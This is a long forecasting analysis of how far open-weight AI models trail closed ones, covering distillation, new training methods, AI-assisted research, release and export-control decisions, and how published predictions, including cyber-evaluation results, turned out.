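- They can keep only the good answers. If a teacher solves 60% of programming tasks on the first attempt, and its attempts are independent, four attempts will solve 97%. A student trained on the solutions that pass the tests might solve more than 60% at the first attempt. Attempts are never fully independent, so the real gain is smaller.
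- They can start from a distilled model and continue with reinforcement learning of their own.

So an open-weight model that learned partly from closed ones could pass them on an index, and a forecaster shouldn't rule out a negative lag merely because developers distil. But each of these routes is limited as a way to stay ahead. Combining teachers works only until one closed model is best at everything, and filtering needs tasks whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning returns the advantage to whoever has the most computing power and the best training tasks.

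Recent lags are also too short for open models to have caught up by copying alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach the same score. Moonshot could have used Fable 5.1's answers late in training, but it must have built most of K3.1 Pro before Fable 5.1 was available, using its own work and perhaps the answers of older models.

### New methods reset the lag

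OpenAI's reasoning models show how far a new training method can move the frontier. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Their losses on OpenAI's test text are 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876, but without the new method it scored only 137.

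Until about April 2024, the ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year. At that rate, the 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 would have taken almost two years, if the two versions of the index are comparable, but OpenAI achieved it in seven months. A developer that had matched OpenAI's pretraining would still have been far behind.

The jump appears at once in the score gap but not in the backward-looking lag. Suppose the best closed model scores 100, the best open-weight model scores 95, and the lag is four months. A new method then lifts the closed frontier to 115 overnight. The gap grows from 5 points to 20, but the lag is still four months because closed models first reached 95 four months ago. After that, the lag depends on how soon anyone copies the method. If an open-weight model reaches 108 after five months, the lag is five months. If no better open-weight model is released for ten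 months, the lag grows to 14 months.

DeepSeek-R1 was an early copy that scored between OpenAI's previous best model and o1. Its lag was therefore only 34 days, although o1 itself stayed unmatched for 220. A forecaster who extrapolated from the 34 days would have assumed the catch-up was complete when it had just begun. Short lags just after a new method appears are a poor guide to the next lag, and Cloutier and colleagues try to deal with this by using eras to measure each catch-up separately.

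A projection should allow for another reset, though nobody can predict when it will come. Tillman (2026) describes one candidate in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. Reasoning models do better when they can compute for longer on each task, but many stop improving beyond the amount they used in training. Some newer models keep improving well past that point, and Tillman thinks labs are still learning how to achieve this. If this becomes the main source of progress, it will favour developers that can afford to run a model for a very long time on one task, and it would be harder to copy cheaply than o1's method was.

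### AI that speeds up closed research

Closed developers also use their own models to do research, which could permanently speed up their progress. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if METR includes other labs' models.

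AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration matters for the lag because open-weight developers can also use AI to write code, but they can't as easily buy more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power for experiments, and that counting this reduces AI's share to less than half. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. A follower with the same staff and AI tools as the leader, but a tenth of the computing power for research, would make its own discoveries at 35% of the leader's speed and would have to get the rest by copying.

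Under the two-trend rule, if closed models start improving twice as fast and keep that pace while open-weight models don't speed up, a six-month lag becomes a year within twelve months. With the 1.4-fold figure, the lag grows by 0.29 months each month and reaches about nine and a half months over the same period.

METR compared progress since October 2025 with the period before. If closed models have advanced 1.4 times as fast since then, the lag should have been about 1.7 months longer by May 2026. The daily average lag did rise by 1.8 months between 2025 and the first eight months of 2026, but the match is probably a coincidence, because DeepSeek-R1 made the 2025 average unusually low. Within 2026, the lag at release fell from 173 days for Kimi K2.5 to 144 for Kimi K3, although a steadily faster closed frontier should have made it rise. Either open-weight developers sped up too, or closed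 models accelerated less than METR's central estimate.

Like METR's results, other evidence suggests acceleration, but how much depends on what one measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, far more than the twofold gain in model progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. The ECI has sped up much less. Such estimates are also sensitive to the starting point. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, cites Anthropic's figures, in which progress is 1.9 times faster if the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3 times faster if it comes one model later, at Opus 4.6.

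The frontier can speed up without the lag growing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. Open-weight developers learned the new method within months, and the open and closed frontiers both sped up. Research done by AI may spread less easily than a single idea that competitors can read about, because the tools improve with each unreleased model and the companies guard the details. To protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the current acceleration. If he is right to expect it to continue, past lags will be a poor guide to future ones within a year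 or two.

### A lasting lag or convergence

Lambert considers a lasting lag of six to nine months the most likely outcome by far. Open-weight developers have the talent and computing power to keep following closed developers on established benchmarks, but closed developers keep finding new and more valuable tasks. He expects open-weight models to stay closest in programming, where public code and automatic tests supply plenty of training material. Closed developers have their clearest advantage where training depends on real use. Millions of people bring varied problems to tools such as Claude Code, and the company running such a tool can train on how those attempts turn out. Developers who publish weights for others to run see much less of this data.

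He also expects money to matter more than ability. Chinese open-weight developers might run into funding difficulties as early as late 2026, and he thinks these would affect their models three to nine months later. Forecasters could therefore use news about funding as an early sign of a change in the lag.

The argument for convergence starts from Cloutier and colleagues' remark that nothing stays secret forever, and holds that followers get better with practice at working out each new advance. The compute formula gives this argument some support. An efficiency gain that spreads to everyone soon lets a small developer reach any fixed level of capability, after which the lag no longer matters to someone who needs only that level.

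But the frontier, unlike a fixed level of capability, keeps moving. The lag will keep shrinking only if followers learn methods faster, or if their compute grows faster than the leaders'. Either can happen for a while, but neither can bring the lag to zero, because a developer that waits to see what works will finish later than the one that tried it first. Parity requires open-weight developers to make their own discoveries at about the leaders' rate. Lambert mentions two that might be enough: a way to combine separately trained expert models and a hundredfold cut in the cost of training. He regards predicting them as closer to science fiction than to science.

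On this evidence, a lasting lag is the better central assumption, and the lag is more likely to widen than to reverse. The measured lags fit this assumption. A reversal would require an event that has not happened yet, while unequal computing power and AI-assisted research, which could widen the lag, already exist. The following observations would be reasons to revise the assumption.

| Cause | Direction | What would show it |
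|---|---|---|
| Closed developers' computing power grows faster than open-weight developers' | Widen | The ratio between their largest training runs rises from year to year |
| Both grow at the same rate and methods spread as before | Stall | Lags at release scatter around the same average over several closed generations |
| Methods spread faster | Shrink | Open-weight models gain a new skill soon after a closed model shows it, on private tests as well as public ones |
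| Distillation | Shrink, but not below zero by itself | Open-weight models trail widely available closed models by less than those with restricted access |
| A new training method | Widen, then shrink as others copy it | The score gap jumps on one kind of task before the lag moves |
| AI-assisted research at closed developers | Widen | The closed frontier speeds up and several open-weight records in a row have longer lags |
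| Funding trouble at open-weight developers | Widen | Cancelled funding rounds, then weaker or fewer releases three to nine months later |
| An original method from an open-weight developer | Reverse | An open-weight model is first to a score on private tests, and closed developers take months to match it |

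## How release decisions and laws change the lag

The lag is measured between released models, so a company can change it by releasing a model, delaying it or keeping it private, even if nobody's technology has improved. In April 2026, for example, Meta could have cut the lag by about six months by publishing the weights of a model it was already selling access to. Governments can also change the lag by holding up releases of open or frontier models.

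### The public and the private frontier

The public closed frontier includes only models that customers can use, while the private frontier also includes models that a developer has finished but not released.

Suppose a closed developer finishes a model on 1 March and releases it on 1 July. An equally good open-weight model comes out on 1 September. It is two months behind the public frontier and six months behind the private one. If the closed developer had chosen another release date, only the public lag would have changed:

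| Closed model released | Open-weight model released | Lag behind the public frontier | Lag behind the private frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 1 September | 5 months | 6 months |
| 1 July | 1 September | 2 months | 6 months |
| 1 October | 1 September | −1 month | 6 months |

Raschka calculates a lag of 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, counting from Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic had finished the underlying model, Mythos, 114 days before that release. If so, Ergo was 289 days behind the private frontier.

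A model may also have a limited release before its general release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, about two months before the general release of Fable 5. Defenders in that group could start preparing in April, but everyone else had to wait until June. A forecaster can measure the lag from either date, but a series of public lags should leave out limited releases.

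Cloutier and colleagues discuss these waits to answer a possible objection to their halving trend, that open-weight models only seem to catch up faster now because OpenAI and Anthropic spend longer on safety testing than Moonshot and Z.ai do. They reply that long waits are not new, since GPT-4's was 218 days. But their recent catch-up times start from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and they don't give the wait for either model. The 114-day wait for Mythos also depends on a guess about when training ended. If Anthropic had finished training it in early November 2025 instead of mid-February, the wait would have been as long as GPT-4's.

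A delay on the closed side doesn't always shorten the lag, because open-weight developers may need to see a model before they can match it, for instance to distil it. If w is the delay in days, and the open-weight release slips by k days for each day of delay, then

change in lag = −w × (1 − k).

If open-weight developers work independently, k is 0 and delaying the closed model's release by 60 days shortens the lag by 60 days. If they can't start until the closed model is out, k is 1 and the lag stays the same. With a k of 0.5, the lag falls by 30 days.

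Governments have caused such delays too. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. This had little effect on the measured lag, because a closed model counts from its first release. One of the two was probably Fable 5, which was first released on 9 June. Counting from 1 July instead would shorten the lag by 22 days for any open-weight model that matches it.

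Government action before a release can matter more. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a June executive order called for government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The White House plan reported in August would exempt open models from review. If reviews delayed every closed model by 30 days and no open-weight models, the measured lag could fall by up to 30 days. It would fall by less if companies let officials test a model during their own testing.

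### Weights that come late or never

Delaying an open model's release adds to the lag. ITHome's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities. The model's lag at release was therefore two weeks longer than it might have been.

The delay probably didn't change the overall lag on the Intelligence Index, because GLM-5.3 scored 60, the same as Kimi K3, whose weights had been out for a month. It did affect the lag on cyber tasks, where GLM-5.3 became the leading open-weight model.

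Mozilla's September ranking has a separate category for models whose developers have promised weights but not released them. Forecasters should also separate these models and count them as closed until the weights are available, since developers can change their minds.

Forecasters also need a rule for licences. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, lists the weights under the company's own licence. According to ITHome, an organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a safety review before offering the model to others as a service. GLM-5.3 still counts as open-weight, because anyone can download and run it, but customers of a very large cloud company might have to wait longer for it.

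Some companies keep their best models closed. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026 with an ECI score of 155.11, as available only through the company's service. That day, the best open-weight model was 244 days behind, counting from the release of GPT-5, the first closed model to match it. The first closed models to score above Muse Spark were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released on 5 February. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag would have dropped to 62 days. Muse Spark's score is uncertain, but even at the bottom of its error range, the lag would have dropped to 141 days.

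Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen 3.6 Plus closed did not change the lag. The model scored slightly higher than the open-weight leader, Kimi K2.5, but GPT-5 was the first closed model to match either of them. Alibaba's earlier closed model, Qwen3-Max, scored lower than the open-weight Qwen3 that the company had published two months before. Withholding a model affects the overall lag only if that model would have passed a frontier closed model that no open model had yet passed.

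Meta has apparently released an open-weight version of its model since then. Amazon (2026) includes a model called Muse Spark Open among the open-weight models it compares with Ergo. Muse Spark Open scored 56.6 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, far below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 77.9.

### Dependence on a few developers

Three Chinese companies made the seven open-weight models that set ECI records between January 2025 and July 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot each made three, and Alibaba made one. Moonshot set all the 2026 records, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro also leads on Raschka's index.

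A forecaster can test how much this matters by removing Moonshot and recalculating the lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind when it came out on 20 April. The next-best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The first closed model to match it in the May scores was GPT-5, so without Moonshot the lag that day would have been 256 days.

That increase of 103 days disappears with the September scores, because GLM-5.1 then has the same first closed match as Kimi K2.6.

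An average over many days is less sensitive to a single comparison. This table repeats the calculation for January to May with the May scores, leaving out Moonshot and counting GLM-5.1 as open-weight:

| Days in 2026 | Best open-weight model without Moonshot | First closed match | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January–6 April | DeepSeek-V3.2, then GLM-5 | o3 | 307.5 days |
| 7 April–28 May | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5 | 268.5 days |

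Without Moonshot, the overall average lag is 294 days, or 9.7 months, compared with 7.0 months with it. Moonshot therefore shortened the average by 2.7 months, assuming that the other developers would have released the same models on the same dates without it. They might instead have hurried to take its place, or done worse without its published research.

By December there was an American substitute. Because of Ergo, the lag on Raschka's index on 3 December would have been at most 177 days without Kimi K3.1 Pro, instead of 93. Amazon also published these results:

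| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| FMR-Bench (Amazon's own tasks) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

Amazon drew the FMR-Bench tasks from its own businesses and kept them out of Ergo's training data. Ergo's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro on these tasks may partly reflect Amazon's familiarity with that kind of work, so it doesn't show that Ergo is better in general. But the results suggest that a second developer can now come close to Moonshot.

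Users will probably take longer to switch. Mozilla found that in August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. In Interconnects, Lambert predicts that American open models will slowly regain users starting in early 2027.

### China's draft export controls

Because Chinese companies lead the open frontier, Chinese law could affect the lag more than American law does. On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and science issued a notice proposing to add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026).

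ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) gives the thresholds for large models as training compute above 10^26 operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. Its source is a post by an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed the parameter limit, as Chan (2026) notes in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The compute threshold is much further from being reached. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, about a seventeenth of the limit. The capability threshold matters most for the lag, because a Chinese model that sets an open-weight record will usually be in the global top ten. In Mozilla's ranking for 1 September, the top four models were closed and the next four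 were open.

The draft treats open releases leniently, however. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), Xie and Huang report that, according to the commerce ministry, open-source releases would get automatic licences almost as soon as a company files. Technology that is already public is exempt, so the rules would not affect the Kimi K3 weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not offering access to them over the internet. Because internet access is not covered, companies have a small reason to keep a model closed, but few would give up an open release to avoid a quick filing.

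The bans are a bigger risk to open releases than the restrictions, because automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies. China would ban exports of large models trained on "core data" and of technology for generating malicious code with AI. It would restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software vulnerabilities. A strong general-purpose model can do some of both cyber tasks, and it is unclear how officials would classify it. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) says the ministry wants to prevent misuse and loss of control. That could become an argument for treating models with strong cyber skills more strictly.

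Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December. Companies must already register before exporting any of the listed technologies. They must give the recipient and destination country on the registration form, which makes little sense for a file that anyone can download.

So far the registration requirement doesn't seem to have delayed releases much. According to the CCTV-affiliated account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, six days after the notice. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the requirement was in force.

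If China replaced automatic approval with a 60-day review, the lag at release would rise by up to 60 days for Chinese models and then stay there. Stopping all new Chinese open releases would have a larger but delayed effect, because people would still have copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model's lag would grow by a day each day until someone outside China released a better open model.

Raschka's index gives a rough idea of how long that might take. Closed models took 84 days to get from Ergo's score to Kimi K3.1 Pro's. If American open-weight developers moved at the same speed, they would pass Kimi K3.1 Pro in late February 2027, when its lag would be about 175 days, almost three times its lag at release but about the same as Ergo's.

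### The American debate on open weights

The United States has also considered restrictions, but Mozilla wrote in September 2026 that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", and the vetting plan reported in August exempted open models. This could still change. In Interconnects, Lambert expects new calls for bans whenever a closed model causes alarm, as Claude Mythos did.

He also thinks a ban would be impossible to carry out. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with serving it to many users, so if the United States banned open models above a compute threshold, another country would eventually train and publish them. Americans would then get those models with less oversight than before.

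How well this argument works depends on what the law forbids. If the United States had banned American companies from publishing weights, the overall lag on 3 December would still have been 93 days, because the leading open-weight model is Chinese. But the ban would have removed Ergo and left the open frontier more dependent on Moonshot.

A ban on using Chinese weights in the United States would also leave the overall lag at 93 days. But for American companies that obeyed it, Ergo would probably be the best open-weight model available, and the lag would be 177 days. Lambert's objection is weaker here, since large companies and cloud providers would mostly comply. The objection remains strong for security, because a criminal could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

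### Stalled, widening and reversed lags

In a stall, open-weight developers keep releasing better models, but each one is about as far behind as the last. The ECI records from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3 came 92 days apart on average. If open-weight models kept arriving at that interval, each 144 days behind, the lag would rise to 236 days just before each release and drop back to 144 days.

If open releases stop altogether, the lag grows by one day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and would be 429 days behind a year later. Developers might stop because they run out of money, lose permission to publish, or decide to sell access instead. The lag would grow without limit only if every developer capable of beating the last open-weight record stopped publishing. If only Moonshot stopped, the lag would grow until a competitor released an open model better than Moonshot's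 last one.

A forecaster can't tell these two situations apart at first, because the lag grows by one day per day in both. The length of the wait gives some indication. If record-setting releases came at random, once every 92 days on average, the chance of waiting more than s days for the next one would be

e^(−s/92).

This gives a 25% chance of waiting at least 129 days, the longest interval between those ECI records, and a 5% chance of waiting at least 276 days. A wait until mid-March 2027 for a successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore be unremarkable, but a wait until August would be a strong sign that something had changed. The actual intervals ranged from 57 to 129 days and were more regular than random ones, so suspecting a change before August would be reasonable.

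When an open-weight model scores higher than every released closed model, its lag is negative, but nobody knows by how much until a closed model matches its score. Suppose an open-weight model scores 110 on 1 March, when the best closed model has 105, and a closed model reaches 110 on 20 April. The lag is −50 days, but on 15 March a forecaster could only have recorded a lead of at least 14 days.

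Leading on one test is much easier than leading overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo beat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, but Amazon's comparison leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, which is well ahead of both on Raschka's index.

An open-weight model could also appear to take the overall lead because closed developers are holding models back. If a closed developer releases a better model a few weeks later, it had probably finished most of the work before the open-weight model came out, so the open-weight model may never have led the private frontier. It would be stronger evidence of a real reversal if several new closed models in a row, from different companies, failed to match the open-weight record.

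## How past projections turned out

The target dates of several published forecasts about open-weight models have now arrived. One forecast put the lag at zero on 3 December 2026. Others covered when open-weight models would match the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview. A forecast from late 2024 was that the lag would shrink during 2025.

### Rules for scoring

A forecast and its outcome must be measured on the same scale, with the same matching rule. For DeepSeek-R1, a forecast of a one-month lag would have looked very accurate on the ECI but inaccurate on Raschka's index, where the lag was more than four months.

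The forecaster also has to set the date for checking the forecast in advance. Otherwise, a critic can make most forecasts look good or bad by choosing the day. On Raschka's index, for example, the lag may have dropped from 194 days to 64 overnight when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

Being right is also easy when nothing changes. Someone who predicts a lag of four months after a year of four-month lags hasn't shown much skill. One remedy is to divide the forecaster's error by the error of a no-change forecast made on the same day with the same information:

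relative error = |forecast − outcome| / |no-change forecast − outcome|.

A relative error below 1 means the forecaster beat the no-change forecast. Suppose the lag is five months, the forecaster predicts two, and the lag turns out to be four. The forecaster missed by two months and the no-change forecast by one, so the relative error is 2. This ratio becomes very large when the no-change forecast is almost exactly right, so it helps to quote the two errors as well.

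Some forecasts estimate how long an open-weight model will take to match a particular closed one. The outcome is then a forward-looking lag, and the no-change forecast is that matching will take as long as it has recently.

### Doubleword's line to zero

A chart of the Intelligence Index that people were sharing online showed open models' lag shrinking since about the summer of 2024. In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, responded in *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) by drawing a line on which the lag reaches zero on 3 December.

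The lag on 3 December wasn't zero. Raschka put it at 93 days, with Kimi K3.1 Pro as the open-weight leader.

A forecast of no change from Raschka's figure would have been much more accurate than the line. By yaroslavvb's count, which uses the same index as Dborin's, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind when it came out in late April and about 3.5 months, or 107 days, behind by early June. The no-change forecast would have missed the June lag by 14 days. The line missed it by 93 days, an error between six and seven times as large.

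The exact ratio is weak evidence. Raschka used the Progress Index instead of the Intelligence Index, and the two might give Kimi K3.1 Pro lags that differ by weeks or months. The date also happened to favor the no-change forecast, which could have been 87 days too low on 3 November.

The conclusion that the extrapolated line failed is safer. The lag on Dborin's index would have been zero only if Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored at least as high as the best closed model. On the Progress Index it only matched a three-month-old model, so a tie for first place on another index from the same company would be surprising.

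Dborin had doubts from the start, and he repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had measured. The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months for the whole period. He concluded that, depending on the measure, the forecast could be parity by Christmas or a steady five-month lag that might even be growing.

His breakdown also suggests why the trend line was fragile. On the coding benchmark, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most of the others the lag had grown moderately. An average rise of about 0.8 months on the other 17 benchmarks would cancel out that 13- or 14-month fall. If coding produced much of the fall in the overall index, there was little room left by June for more improvement from that source, because the coding lag couldn't shrink by another 13 months unless open-weight models took a long lead.

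The flat average of just under five months is almost two months above Raschka's figure for December. A fair test would require the same 18-benchmark average for December. Still, the forecast toward the end of Dborin's post was better than the one in its title.

### Forecasts for matching Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured the advance by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, the Cyber ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released 16 days later, was about three months ahead of that trend.

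People soon asked when they would be able to download a similar model. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at Wharton and writes about AI, estimated 8 to 12 months. Andrew Strait of AISI estimated 5 to 7 months. A web page called Citizen Hacker listed how long open-weight models had taken to catch up, and those times had fallen from 440 days to 106.

A forecaster in this position can hold one of two things constant. The first is the lag. AISI's internal tests had found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025, so an unchanged lag means a wait of 6 to 10 months for Mythos Preview. The second is the speed at which open-weight models improve. At their old speed, they would need those 6 to 10 months plus another seven to make up the jump:

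wait = usual lag + months by which the closed model is ahead of trend.

That gives 13 to 17 months. The two assumptions produce the same forecast when the closed frontier moves steadily, but different forecasts after a jump. Strait's range is close to the lower half of the unchanged-lag forecast, and Mollick's lies mostly between the two.

### AISI's estimate in July

In July AISI published its first estimate of the cyber lag, 4 to 7 months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. At every difficulty level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. CAISI had also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

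The higher figure comes from a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's range has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

This second lag depends on where the test ends. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11, then stalled. If the range had ended there, the two models would have matched and the measured lag would have been four months. AISI can't tell from the results whether a model stalls because it lacks a cyber skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. It also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges.

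AISI presented the lag of 4 to 7 months as a narrowing from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Results on short tasks support this, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was only five months behind on them. On the 32-step cyber range, however, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the closed cyber frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag there must have been more than seven months, so the narrowing is less certain for long attacks.

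AISI also warned that its estimate did not predict whether later open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched only closed models from February or earlier.

Kimi K3's test results soon seemed to justify the warning. AISI and CAISI found that it performed well below the leading closed models on the same 32-step range. NIST also reports results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting known software flaws. Kimi K3 reached the most serious outcome on none of the 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models reached it on 20 on average. Yet by the end of July, Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model on the general ECI, only 144 days behind the frontier. A forecaster who applied that general lag to cyber skills would have expected much better cyber results.

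### Did GLM-5.3 match it?

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, 143 days after Mythos Preview. Whether that ended the wait depends on who did the testing.

Z.ai's own numbers were the most favorable to its model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Claude Fable 5. But by then CyberGym was a poor measure of the lag. Epoch AI had written in June that it suspected the benchmark was essentially saturated, and a test can't separate strong models if they all score near the maximum. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai also published a result on ExploitBench, which leaves more room for differences.

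At the end of September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They know Mythos Preview better than outside testers do, but Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and their article criticises the release of GLM-5.3 for its weak safeguards, so a forecaster should want a second opinion. They also cite a CAISI assessment from 17 September, which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That ranking covers only open-weight models, so it doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with a closed one.

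Epoch AI's index put GLM-5.3 lower. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores on the Cyber ECI in October:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, limited | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October | 171 |

GLM-5.3 hadn't reached Mythos Preview by this measure, but it was close to GPT-5.5. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests, so a two-point difference could easily disappear.

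Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found to be very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. An open-weight model could therefore match published results for "Mythos Preview" and still trail the stronger version that the forecasts were about.

The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 long scenarios (23%) at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though it still trailed the leading models. On a similar Irregular benchmark, Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed 29% of its runs. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model that succeeds once in many attempts at a scenario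 gets full credit under the first measure and little under the second. If the scenarios were the same and each had the same number of attempts, GLM-5.3 would have completed at most 23% of its runs, fewer than Mythos Preview.

Most of the outside evidence therefore puts GLM-5.3 a little short of Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI's headline from this analysis, a cyber lag of six to seven months, also needs care when compared with AISI's figure of four to seven months. AISI compared release dates, while Mantell and Stewart counted back from October, eight weeks after GLM-5.3 came out. The first generally available closed model in the table to score above GLM-5.3 was GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. The lag was therefore 127 days, or 4.2 months, when GLM-5.3's weights came out, and six months by 23 October. Most of the difference from AISI's figure comes from measuring the lag at the later date.

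### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

The next test came in December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's model with the successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released on 9 June. AISI used three new ranges with stronger defences than its earlier ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

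| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network, 23 steps, starting inside | 3 of 10 attempts completed, average step 20 | 2 of 10 completed, average step 19 |
| Harder version, starting outside | 1 of 10 completed | None completed, best attempt reached step 21 |
| Network with no known weaknesses | None of 12 | None of 12 |

Both models used the same tools and software. AISI turned off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it.

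Ten attempts are too few to show that two models are equal. At 95% confidence, a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and for 2 of 10 the range is about 3% to 56%. These results could occur even if one model were twice as reliable as the other. The average number of steps is more informative because every attempt contributes to it, and the two models' averages were also close.

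Both models scored zero on the third range, so it can't show which is better. Both trail the newest closed models there, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every completed run.

AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Faisal gives a lag of about four and a half months, measured to the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The lag is 148 days, or 4.9 months, if measured to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights.

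Even that may be too short, because Mythos 5 may not have been the first closed model at this level. According to Epoch AI, it was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on the new ranges, the lag was 211 days, or 6.9 months. Both figures fall within AISI's July estimate of 4 to 7 months, so a no-change forecast from July was right. The test of that forecast is imperfect, because AISI changed the ranges in between.

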